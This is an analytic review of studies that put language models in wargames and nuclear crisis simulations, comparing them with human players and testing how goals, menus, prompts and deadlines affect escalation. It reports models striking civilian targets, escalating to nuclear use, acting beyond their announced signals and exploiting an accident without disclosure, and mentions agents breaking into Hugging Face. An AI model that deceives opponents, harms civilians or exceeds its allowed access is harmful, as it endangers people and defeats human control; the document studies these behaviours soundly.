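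The human committee threatened to use force, launched cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 chose high-level talks and defensive measures. When China attacked an American satellite, the committee told Beijing that it considered the attack an act of war, while GPT-4 explored legal remedies. GPT-4 did not signal that it might escalate until late in the game, as Chinese forces massed.

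The GPT-4 committee was more cautious than the human one but got a worse result. China backed down against the people, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. Jaffer and Jones suggest that the people's threats deterred China and that GPT-4's restraint encouraged it. If they are right, a low escalation score, based only on counting aggressive moves, can hide the risk that an opponent may take advantage of a side that avoids every confrontation.

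However, the game was played only once, and Americans played China. They were also present for some of the human committee's conversations, so they may have known how determined its members were, while they could judge GPT-4 only by its moves. A different group of players might have seen the escorts as a provocation and fired on them.

GPT-4 did better as a source of ideas. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public information campaign, none of which the human committee had considered. The committee members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such proposals from a staff member or an AI assistant. But GPT-4 also did not answer some questions, and the organisers did not repeat them, to keep the game realistic.

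### Students and newer models

The human players in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* by Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) were graduate students at American universities rather than serving officials. The six models were recent: Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. Three of the four exercises were about international tensions in the Middle East, around Taiwan and in the Arctic. The fourth, about a wildfire in the United States, lasted one round instead of two.

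Each group of students represented one country or organisation. In every round, it chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six options. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices between 25 per cent (Grok) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 per cent (Mistral) and 33 per cent (Gemini and ChatGPT).

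The second-round figures are very low, given that picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. The comparison may be unfair to the models, though. The students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas the prompt published by Solopova and colleagues has a model choose for both rounds at once, and for every country in the exercise. Without seeing what the other countries did, a model will naturally diverge from the students in the second round.

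A model can differ from the students by choosing a milder action, so low agreement does not mean more escalation. The instructors had rated every action on a six-step scale from low to extreme severity. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. Severity rose most for Mistral and least for Qwen, with the students in between. If the instructors offered harsher options in the second round, that alone could have caused the increase.

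The models' explanations sounded calmer than their choices. About a third of the explanations were mainly about stability and de-escalation, a category that also covered deterrence, and few were openly adversarial. An officer who reads only an agent's reasons could easily miss that its proposals are becoming more severe.

These three comparisons do not support a general claim that agents escalate more than people. People were more aggressive in one game, results were mixed in another, and both sides escalated in the exercises with students.

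### Strikes on civilian targets

An escalation ladder can place lawful and unlawful attacks at the same level. Bombing a depot and bombing a hospital could both count as a limited air strike. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models do. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions.

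All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall also scored how much civilian harm the models accepted, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after a few turns would therefore have made the models look safer than they were.

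Drinkall had models play against each other and did not claim to predict how a version adapted for military use would behave. For an armed force, the differences between models matter more than the absolute rates. If one model chooses almost four times as many civilian strikes as another in the same simulations, a procurement office that selects one for its price or speed is also deciding how much legal risk to accept.

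### A nuclear tournament

The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

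Each turn, a model assesses the situation, then predicts its opponent's next move. Next, it announces what it intends to do (the signal) and chooses what it will actually do (the action), which can differ from the signal. Both sides choose at the same time and learn of each other's signals only afterwards. Territory moves towards the side that took the more severe action, and a big enough lead wins the game.

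The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, which they saw as descriptions without numbers. Payne gave each option a value for his analysis, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The table shows how often each model reached four levels of the ladder. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7 per cent represents one appearance.

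| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Claude threatened cities more often than the other models did but never attacked one. It won the most games, eight of the twelve it played against other models. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent enemy first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a random accident in the game escalated a less severe action it had chosen. It was far more restrained in games without a deadline.

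Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had signalled about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude kept to its signal in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but 60 per cent of its most severe actions went beyond what it had announced. An opponent who had learned to trust Claude's signals early in a crisis would have been badly prepared for its later actions.

### Unused concessions and failed threats

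Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. In about 650 choices, no model took any of them, even when it was losing. Models did sometimes use less force than in the turn before, but the mildest action any of them chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times. An agent that behaved like this as an adviser might not suggest the kind of bargain that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis.

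Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear threats. They de-escalated in the next turn after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear actions, most of which stopped short of actual use. For actions at the level of tactical nuclear use or above, Payne gives 18 per cent in his main text and 14 per cent in an appendix, where the figure is based on just 28 cases. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" (27 per cent), about the same rate as for nuclear actions in general. To judge whether the threats had any effect, one would have to compare these rates with how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary moves.

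### What the 95 and 86 per cent refer to

The tournament's most widely quoted result, that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, has some basis in Payne's paper. In his main results, Payne gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, the lowest form of which is announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Later in the paper, he writes that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use. Both statements can be true, since each would mean 20 of the 21 games.

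The number of games in which a side fired a nuclear weapon may be slightly lower than Payne's figure. Payne counts every action with a value of 450 or more as tactical use, but two of the options above that level are threats to attack cities. Three times, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figure also includes limited strikes on military targets. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times in the tournament, and only Gemini did so by choice.

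The game's software randomly caused the accidental escalations that occurred in 86 per cent of games, but some press accounts wrongly attributed them to the models. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance that the software would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action had changed was told that it was an accident.

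If each nuclear action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, a game with 19 of them has an 86 per cent chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.86). The figure therefore mostly reflects the odds Payne set and how often the models chose nuclear actions. The games do show something about how models respond to accidents. Gemini, for example, planned to exploit the reputation for recklessness that an accident had given it, when it could have told its opponent what had happened. The accidents also make the table harder to interpret, since they account for both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars and may account for some of the entries at lower levels.

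### People, older models and newer ones

Payne's wargame had no human players, so it doesn't show whether models escalate more than people would in the same scenarios under the same rules. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But real leaders know that millions of people could die, while a player in a wargame risks only losing the game. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues for the view that models are "significantly more aggressive than human participants", but that study's results were mixed and concerned older models in a different crisis.

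Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, which has since happened. The newest models in the six studies, those tested by Solopova and colleagues, date from early 2026 or before, so none of the studies covers the models that armed forces could buy in late 2026.

The experiments by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne cannot show whether newer models are more dangerous, because their scenarios were too different. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, while their successors did so in most of Payne's games. But Rivera and colleagues started a third of their simulations without any conflict and let the agents trade and negotiate with seven other countries, whereas Payne put two nuclear rivals in the middle of a crisis. Researchers would have to run old and new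 models through the same game, ideally alongside people, to compare them.

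## Whether the escalation comes from the model or from the game

A model in a wargame may escalate because of its training, or because of the scenario, goals and list of actions that the researchers gave it. A military needs to know which. If training is the cause, it should look for a different model. If the game is the cause, almost any model could produce a dangerous plan when an officer words the task badly.

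### Five possible causes

Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by Kahn, Thomas Schelling and others, are about threats and resolve. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use or how to tolerate defeat. Panda and Reddie add that governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing the threat. Officials voice their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them.

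Payne raises the possibility that safety training, in which companies reward a model for answers that people prefer, also contributes to escalation. It might, for example, teach the model a restraint that holds in ordinary conditions but fails under stress, which would fit GPT-5.2's aggression in games with a deadline.

The game itself could also cause the escalation. A menu full of military actions may lead a model to use them, and a goal that rewards winning may make compromise look like failure. A model also has nothing to lose. Payne notes in *Shall we play a game*, his King's College London summary of the tournament, that the models showed little horror at all-out nuclear war, although the game included reminders of how devastating it would be.

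| Suspected cause | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Training texts | Models escalate in most games, even without a menu or an order to win |
| Safety training | Models stay calm in mild crises and turn aggressive in desperate ones |
| Menu of actions | Models escalate less when they can write their own moves |
| Goals | Models escalate when told to win and otherwise look for a way out |
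| No felt stakes | Models escalate more than people do in the same game, whatever the goal |

### A crisis that stayed calm until one side had to win

The best-known argument that escalation comes from the players' goals is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In their game, AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

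League and Dawson warn that they had only three cases and ran each only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson can't tell whether the goals or the menu explain why their first two versions were so much calmer than his tournament.

But even a few runs can rule out an extreme claim. If each game had a 95 per cent chance of nuclear use, three games in a row without it would happen about once in 8,000 attempts. At 50 per cent, it would happen once in eight. Their game without an order to win was therefore almost certainly less dangerous than Payne's, but could still be very dangerous. The players in the third version also seem to have written their own moves. If so, the freedom to write moves does not prevent nuclear use.

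Red may have used nuclear weapons because it was following an order. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because armed forces always give their agents orders. An officer who asks an agent to destroy the launcher on the lorry sets a goal much like Red's. Asking the agent what the lorry is carrying and how the force could respond leaves more room for restraint.

Payne's scenarios also pushed the models to win. In one, a model playing a rising power wrote that its briefing described an opportunity that might not come again and required it to press its advantage. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the regimes in these scenarios often faced a first strike or annihilation.

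*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) confirms in a much larger experiment that wording matters. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt treated an American takeover as a real possibility. When it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation in the English-language games fell back to nearly its usual level. The models were the same throughout, so the prompt must have caused the difference. But Adl and Williams changed how the prompt described the crisis and did not order any model to win, so their result only partly supports League and Dawson.

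### What models choose from a menu

Listing nuclear weapons among a model's options is not enough to make it use them. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at CSIS and Scale AI gave eight models 76 crises and 75 scenarios about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each crisis, the model advised a real nuclear-armed country and had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The researchers put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order.

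Every model chose a nuclear attack less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and attacks together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

These figures look very different from Payne's, partly because his models made many decisions in each game. A model with a 2 per cent chance of launching a nuclear attack each turn has a 28 per cent chance of launching at least one in 16 turns, about the average length of his games. GPT-5.2 was in both studies, and in Payne's it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of its games. Payne's count includes some threats, and his crises were more extreme, but the gap suggests that the same model behaves differently in a different game.

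To test whether a fixed list of answers kept the models from choosing milder options, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions and let the models answer "none of the above". The models did so in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across all topics they proposed 40 alternatives, usually a combination of listed options or one listed option with conditions attached. For 28 of these, at least one of two reviewers judged the proposal closest to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than usual and four were more forceful. A fixed list can therefore exclude compromises that a model would choose, but the alternatives in this sample did not show a strong preference for peace.

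The menu also can't explain why Payne's models never made a concession, since more than a quarter of the options were concessions. Something in the models' training or goals must have led them to avoid conceding.

The benchmark also shows how much other details matter. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and mentioning a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. Chance also had a large effect. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, so a researcher who runs a game once could easily mistake a chance result for a model's usual behaviour.

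### Signs of training

The clearest evidence that escalation comes from the model's training is an experiment that kept the game the same and varied only the language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives models a fixed history of nine increasingly hostile rounds between two invented countries competing for a resource called oranium. The model makes only the tenth decision, on a scale from doing nothing to a nuclear launch. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Perhaps Japanese texts treat nuclear weapons differently, though the experiment does not show which texts the models drew on.

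League and Dawson saw another sign that a model's moves can come from text it learned in training, this time in a set of Napoleonic wargames. The model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game. It seems to have repeated history instead of responding to the situation. In a new crisis, such a model might repeat a famous Cold War threat when the circumstances call for something else.

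Rivera and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, because the model that escalated most had been trained on text but had no safety training. This counts against the idea that safety training makes models more aggressive in general, though such training could still produce restraint that fails under pressure.

Training texts cannot be the only cause of escalation, however. In the early wargames that Emery studied, nuclear use also became more common when computer models replaced people, and those models had not been trained on strategy books.

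The lack of felt stakes does not explain the escalation by itself either. League and Dawson's players had no more to fear in the first two versions of the game than in the third, yet they avoided war in those two. In George Mason University's 2023 game, GPT-4 was more cautious than the human committee. The lack of stakes might still matter once a model has a reason to escalate, because fear of the consequences will not hold it back.

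### Reducing escalation with a setting or a sentence

If the wording of a task can increase escalation, better wording may reduce it. To test this, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment. They used the version that begins without a conflict and had a small model, Mistral-7B, play all eight countries for 14 simulated days. They chose this model as a hard test because it had little training against harmful answers.

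They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance to negotiating, 20 per cent to a show of force and 10 per cent to an attack. If the setting applied to whole actions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would square these chances and rescale them to add up to 100 per cent. Negotiating would rise to 91 per cent and the attack would fall to 2 per cent. The setting actually applies to each token, but the effect is similar.

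They also tried three additions to the prompt, each of fewer than 50 words. One listed findings from research on escalation. The other two were instructions for the model to write private notes before acting, one on balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others and the other on ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
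| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Research findings added | Less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Notes on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Having the model write notes on de-escalation before each decision more than halved the escalation score, while giving it facts about escalation had little effect. The notes and the lowest temperature setting each cut violent actions by over 80 per cent. Escalation still increased over the 14 days in every version. On the last day, the average score was 11.1 with the original settings and 6.5 with the notes.

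One small model in one scenario is too little evidence for Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Lowering the temperature helps only if the model's most likely choice is mild. If attacking were the choice with a 70 per cent chance in the example above, halving the temperature would raise that chance to 91 per cent. Instructions can also backfire, since GPT-3.5 fired more often when its prompt listed priorities that included avoiding escalation.

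Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and they accept that escalation is sometimes the right choice. But they halved escalation without changing the model, the menu of actions or the scenario, so training alone does not determine how much a model escalates.

### ChatGPT as Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested whether a model could play a convincing adversary against human players. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT 4.0, which acted as Russia (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

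The organisers told ChatGPT to weigh Russia's priorities and the influence of its institutions. Their scoring system also penalised escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model kept up the pressure without starting open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, it sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage of Norwegian aggression and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés disagreed about whether to press on or hold back.

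The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found this mixture of legal claims, deniable action and military pressure recognisable, but they thought ChatGPT was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, whereas the experts expected the real Kremlin to be more volatile and more willing to shock. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied gas that Russia does not sell there. It raised the pressure step by step almost regardless of what NATO did, which some participants thought looked predetermined.

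Wolfe blames the excessive calm partly on the penalty for escalation. This fits the view that goals shape behaviour, but the organisers did not run a version without the penalty, so they can't tell how much it mattered. They also did not have a human team play Russia for comparison.

Wolfe also suggests that models give measured, consensus-style answers because they learn from a broad range of theoretical writing. This is meant to explain why one model was too cautious, but Panda and Reddie also use training texts to explain why models are too aggressive. Because the explanation fits both results, it doesn't predict which one will occur. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which texts a model will draw on in a particular crisis.

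### What games between models can tell us

Panda and Reddie's more basic objection is that games between models produce data only about models. They would rather have AI write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and sort through notes from games with human players.

Their objection applies whenever analysts use model games to predict war. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports that, in model runs, nuclear use was most plausible when a country's situation was critical but its survival was not at stake, and that tabletop exercises gave similar results. This agreement supports the finding less than it seems to, because the models may have learned from the same books as the analysts who took part in the exercises.

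Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models can ever replace people in a professional wargame. People bring grudges, favour some players over others and forget things, and she argues that these flaws make the game more like a real conflict. They also play with survival in mind, whereas a model pursues its assigned goal. She cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as a reason to doubt that a model would follow a game's rules or keep its secrets. Researchers could give a model a grudge or a poor memory, but they would have to know which grudges matter and what people forget, and Cohen thinks nobody understands forgetting well enough.

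Cohen makes an exception for anyone who plans to let models replace people in strategic decisions. League and Dawson base their reply on a broader version of that exception. They accept that games played by models reveal more about models than about people, but they expect people and AI to make future decisions together. If a model will advise a commander or act on its own, the armed force needs to know how it behaves in a crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, similarly argues that the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test agents that influence decisions.

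This reply is convincing for questions about models, but it doesn't support claims about how a war between human leaders would unfold. It holds only if researchers test the model in the role it will have. Having a model play a president shows what it would do with full control. An armed force that wants a model as an adviser also has to learn which options the model leaves out and how often officers follow its advice.

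### An experiment that could separate the causes

League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single model version that its maker cannot update during the study. Players would either set their own goals or receive them from the game, and either write their own moves or choose from a menu, which makes four combinations. The table shows one possible set of results, with invented figures for the share of games that end in nuclear use.

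| | Players write their moves | Players choose from a menu |
|---|---|---|
| **Players set their own goals** | 10% | 15% |
| **One side must win** | 50% | 90% |

In this example, the menu alone adds 5 percentage points and the order to win alone adds 40. If the two effects added up, the combination would produce 55 per cent. The 90 per cent would mean that they reinforce each other, which researchers would miss if they changed only one at a time. With 300 games, 75 in each group, the margin of error would be at most about 11 points either way, small enough to detect differences of this size.

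Comparing menus with free-form moves can mislead if their results are decided differently. Fixed rules can settle the result of a listed action, but an adjudicator has to judge the result of a move that a player invents. If the adjudicator is a language model, it may push the players towards war, which Matlin calls "escalation-through-adjudication". The researchers would therefore need the same adjudicator in all four groups, and should repeat some games with a different one.

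Repeating the experiment with other models would show whether the results depend on the model. If one model escalated in all four groups while the others escalated only when told to win, its training would be the likely cause. To find out which part of the training was responsible, researchers could test an open model before and after safety training, or train a copy of it on accounts of concessions and negotiated endings. Comparing commercial models would not answer this question, because they differ in both their training texts and their safety training.

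Human teams should play the same four versions, since people under orders to win might also use nuclear weapons. The researchers would also need to vary whether the models are told they are playing a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* presents its decision as a move in an academic game, because that got all nine models to engage with it. An armed force would not tell its planning agent that the war was a game, and the agent would also have the force's instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model set up this way may behave differently from the basic version, so a headquarters would have to repeat the main tests on the system it uses.

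## Whether less time leads to more escalation

Critics of delegation fear that faster wars will leave leaders less time and so make them more likely to escalate. "Less time" can mean three things: players may know that a game or crisis will end at a set point, people may have only minutes to decide, or machines may react to each other so fast that people see the results only afterwards, as in Scharre's flash war. Researchers have tested known deadlines on language models and found large effects. They have tested the other two much less, although those are the ones faster agents would cause.

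### Nuclear games with a deadline

In Payne's nuclear tournament, 9 of the 21 games had no stated deadline and 12 had one. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in the games with a deadline. Without a deadline, the most severe action it took in a game had a median value of 175 on Payne's scale, which is the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median was 900, which is higher than a threat to attack cities. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one.

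GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude had almost won by turn 11 and had treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright. Severe actions win territory in Payne's game, so a model that is losing near the end can recover by escalating, and its opponent has few turns left to respond.

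Not every model reacted this way. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline.

The change in GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Excluding the game it played against itself, it reached the tactical level in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, the nine games that reached that level would be split this unevenly only about once in 55 tries.

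A bigger problem, which Payne notes, is that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of one from the other. In his breakdown, GPT-5.2's open-ended games were about a shifting balance of power or the defence of an ally, while its deadline games were about a contest for resources, a military standoff, a feared first strike and a regime fighting to survive. A government that expects to be destroyed may turn to nuclear weapons even without a deadline. During one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 wrote that "existential framing and time pressure" might be biasing its judgement towards the worst case.

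Payne replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which suggests that the deadline mattered. His figures fit a mixture of two causes, the deadline and the stakes. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 to 725 in the contest for resources and at 950 or more when it feared a first strike, so the stakes probably made a difference. But even in the contest for resources, it peaked at least as high as in any open-ended game in the breakdown. Last-minute gambles can't explain all of the escalation, because half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early. To separate the causes, Payne would have to run every scenario with and without a deadline.

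Payne's deadlines also limited only the number of turns. The models went through the same steps on every turn with or without a deadline, so the result does not show what happens when a player has fewer seconds for each move.

### Knowing when the game ends

Chupilkin (2026) makes a cleaner comparison in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* because he changed only what he told the players about the game's length. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game stops as soon as either attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race to delegate, because each agent gains by attacking but both do better in peace than if both attack. Games last at most ten periods. Chupilkin told some players this at the start and told others only that the number of periods was unknown. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of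 each version.

Every game ended in war when the players knew its length, compared with 65 per cent of games when they did not.

Game theorists explain this by reasoning backwards from the last period. In period ten, an agent does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, and keeping the peace can bring no later benefit. Both will therefore attack. An agent that expects this gains by attacking in period nine, while the other may still be holding back. The other agent can work this out too, so the same reasoning applies to period eight and each earlier period, back to the first.

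The models' behavior only partly fit this logic, which implies an attack in the first period. When the end was known, peace lasted an average of 1.7 periods, whereas the games with an unknown end that went to war almost always did so immediately. Knowing the end therefore made war more common without making it start sooner. A shortage of time can't explain the increase, since both versions had the same maximum length.

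Chupilkin also let players send each other messages in games with an unknown end, which cut the share of wars to 42.5 per cent. If machines act faster than governments can exchange messages, leaders may lose some of that benefit. He did not test messages in games with a known end, so it is unclear whether they would have helped there.

The game has no compromises or limited attacks and rewards whoever strikes first, so its war rates are not forecasts. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states. Real governments also rarely face a last move, because they have to live with the consequences. But a crisis can have a similar deadline, such as the expiry of an ultimatum or the arrival of an invasion fleet. An officer who includes that deadline in an agent's task may get a more aggressive plan than one who leaves it out.

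### Agents that lose track of time

An agent can respond to a deadline only if it knows how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time it would take to speak it at 150 words a minute. Some agents learned the limit only at the start, while others also saw the remaining seconds with every message they received.

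Sehgal and colleagues had two copies of GPT-5.1, in the version that ran ChatGPT at the time, negotiate under a time limit. The copies reached a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations when they knew only the total time allowed, and in 32 per cent when they could see the time left. In a separate test with a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, the same model reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time.

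The agents that were given only the total time wrote about 93 words per message, which took 37 seconds. Even the shortest time limit therefore left room for six messages, one more than the model needed to close nearly every deal when the limit was on messages instead of time. The agents could reach agreements, but they did not do so before time ran out.

Less time did lead to less agreement. At 360 seconds, the odds that an agent would accept an offer of a given value were about five times as high as at 240. This is better evidence about the effect of having less time than Payne's or Chupilkin's games, because the amount of time itself varied. But the agents were negotiating over a job, so the result doesn't show that less time makes an attack more likely.

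A planning agent told at 14:00 that it has 20 minutes might still be comparing options at 14:19. The surrounding software should therefore show it the current time, though a countdown may not be enough. In some of the tests, words that conveyed urgency worked better than numbers. Instructing agents to track time themselves helped some models and hurt others.

A visible clock led to more deals in these negotiations, while deadlines in Payne's tournament were associated with more force. One explanation is that a deadline pushes an agent towards whatever will end the game on acceptable terms. That was a deal in the job negotiation and escalation in Payne's games, because none of the models there would make a concession. This remains a guess, since the two experiments used different models. If it is right, an agent that has to settle a crisis by a deadline might behave quite differently from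 one that has to win it.

### People with little time to think

Research on bargaining suggests that time pressure can make agreement either more or less likely. Sehgal and colleagues summarise studies in which people conceded more as a deadline approached, and agreements clustered near it. However, negotiators who cared mainly about their own gains failed to agree and got poor results. If people behave the same way in a crisis, a short deadline could help two leaders who both want a way out and harm two who both want to win. The comparison is limited because leaders in a crisis may fear that the other side will destroy them while they deliberate, a danger that people negotiating a salary don't face.

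Wargames with experts provide little evidence on whether less time leads to more escalation. In George Mason University's game, the human committee and GPT-4 both played turn by turn, and neither had to decide faster than the other. Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of the AI weapon, the training of its crew and China's response, but not how much time the teams had. Neither experiment can show whether the same experts would have chosen differently with less time.

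A rival's speed might affect people even before its machines do anything. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird of RAND expects that a government whose opponent has weapons that decide at machine speed would fear a sudden, crippling attack on its forces and feel pressure to strike first. Like Horowitz, he thinks the fear of losing a fast war could make nuclear use more likely. Laird argues from strategic theory and offers no experimental evidence.

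CSIS came closest to testing this fear in *Algorithmic Stability*, which ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how capable the rival's AI was.

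In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Players who did not know the rival's capabilities used diplomacy more, partly to find out what its AI could do. They also worried that the surveillance they wanted for the same purpose might look like preparation for an attack.

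This is only weak evidence against the idea that a rival's AI makes experienced people use force at once. With 29 players in two groups, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect. Even if a third of one group and more than half of the other had chosen a military strike, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The first round also took place before any fighting, when players had the most reason to be patient.

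More importantly, the two groups differed in what they knew about the rival's AI, not in how fast it acted. The researchers had scripted the same rival moves for everyone in advance. CSIS therefore goes too far in concluding that AI "does not pose risks on its own". CSIS itself expects gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms to make escalation more likely once fighting has started.

### Machines that react to each other

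The most often cited wargame on machine speed is also from RAND, which reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Lead author Yuna Wong and her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. In the scenario, which Wong describes in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China has become the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all four countries have autonomous weapons. The players were people, and the weapons existed only in the game's rules and descriptions.

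RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she says it was "a different game" after the fighting first killed people.

Players also signalled resolve by changing how much freedom their systems had. A government that switches its air defences to automatic gives up some of its own time to reconsider, which can make a threat more believable. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. Leaders may therefore shorten their own decision time on purpose.

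The game is good evidence that people can lose control of fast systems in ways they had not foreseen. It gives little indication of how often this would happen, because RAND calls the report exploratory and the designers had to decide how the imagined weapons behaved. RAND also does not report a version with slower machines, so it is hard to know whether speed caused the escalation or whether the same weapons would have caused it at a slower pace.

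Some of the danger that RAND describes does not depend on speed. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Laird, who contributed to the report, gives the example of a country that reduces its attacks to make room for talks. A weapon programmed to exploit every opportunity could treat the lull as a chance to advance, even if it took an hour to react.

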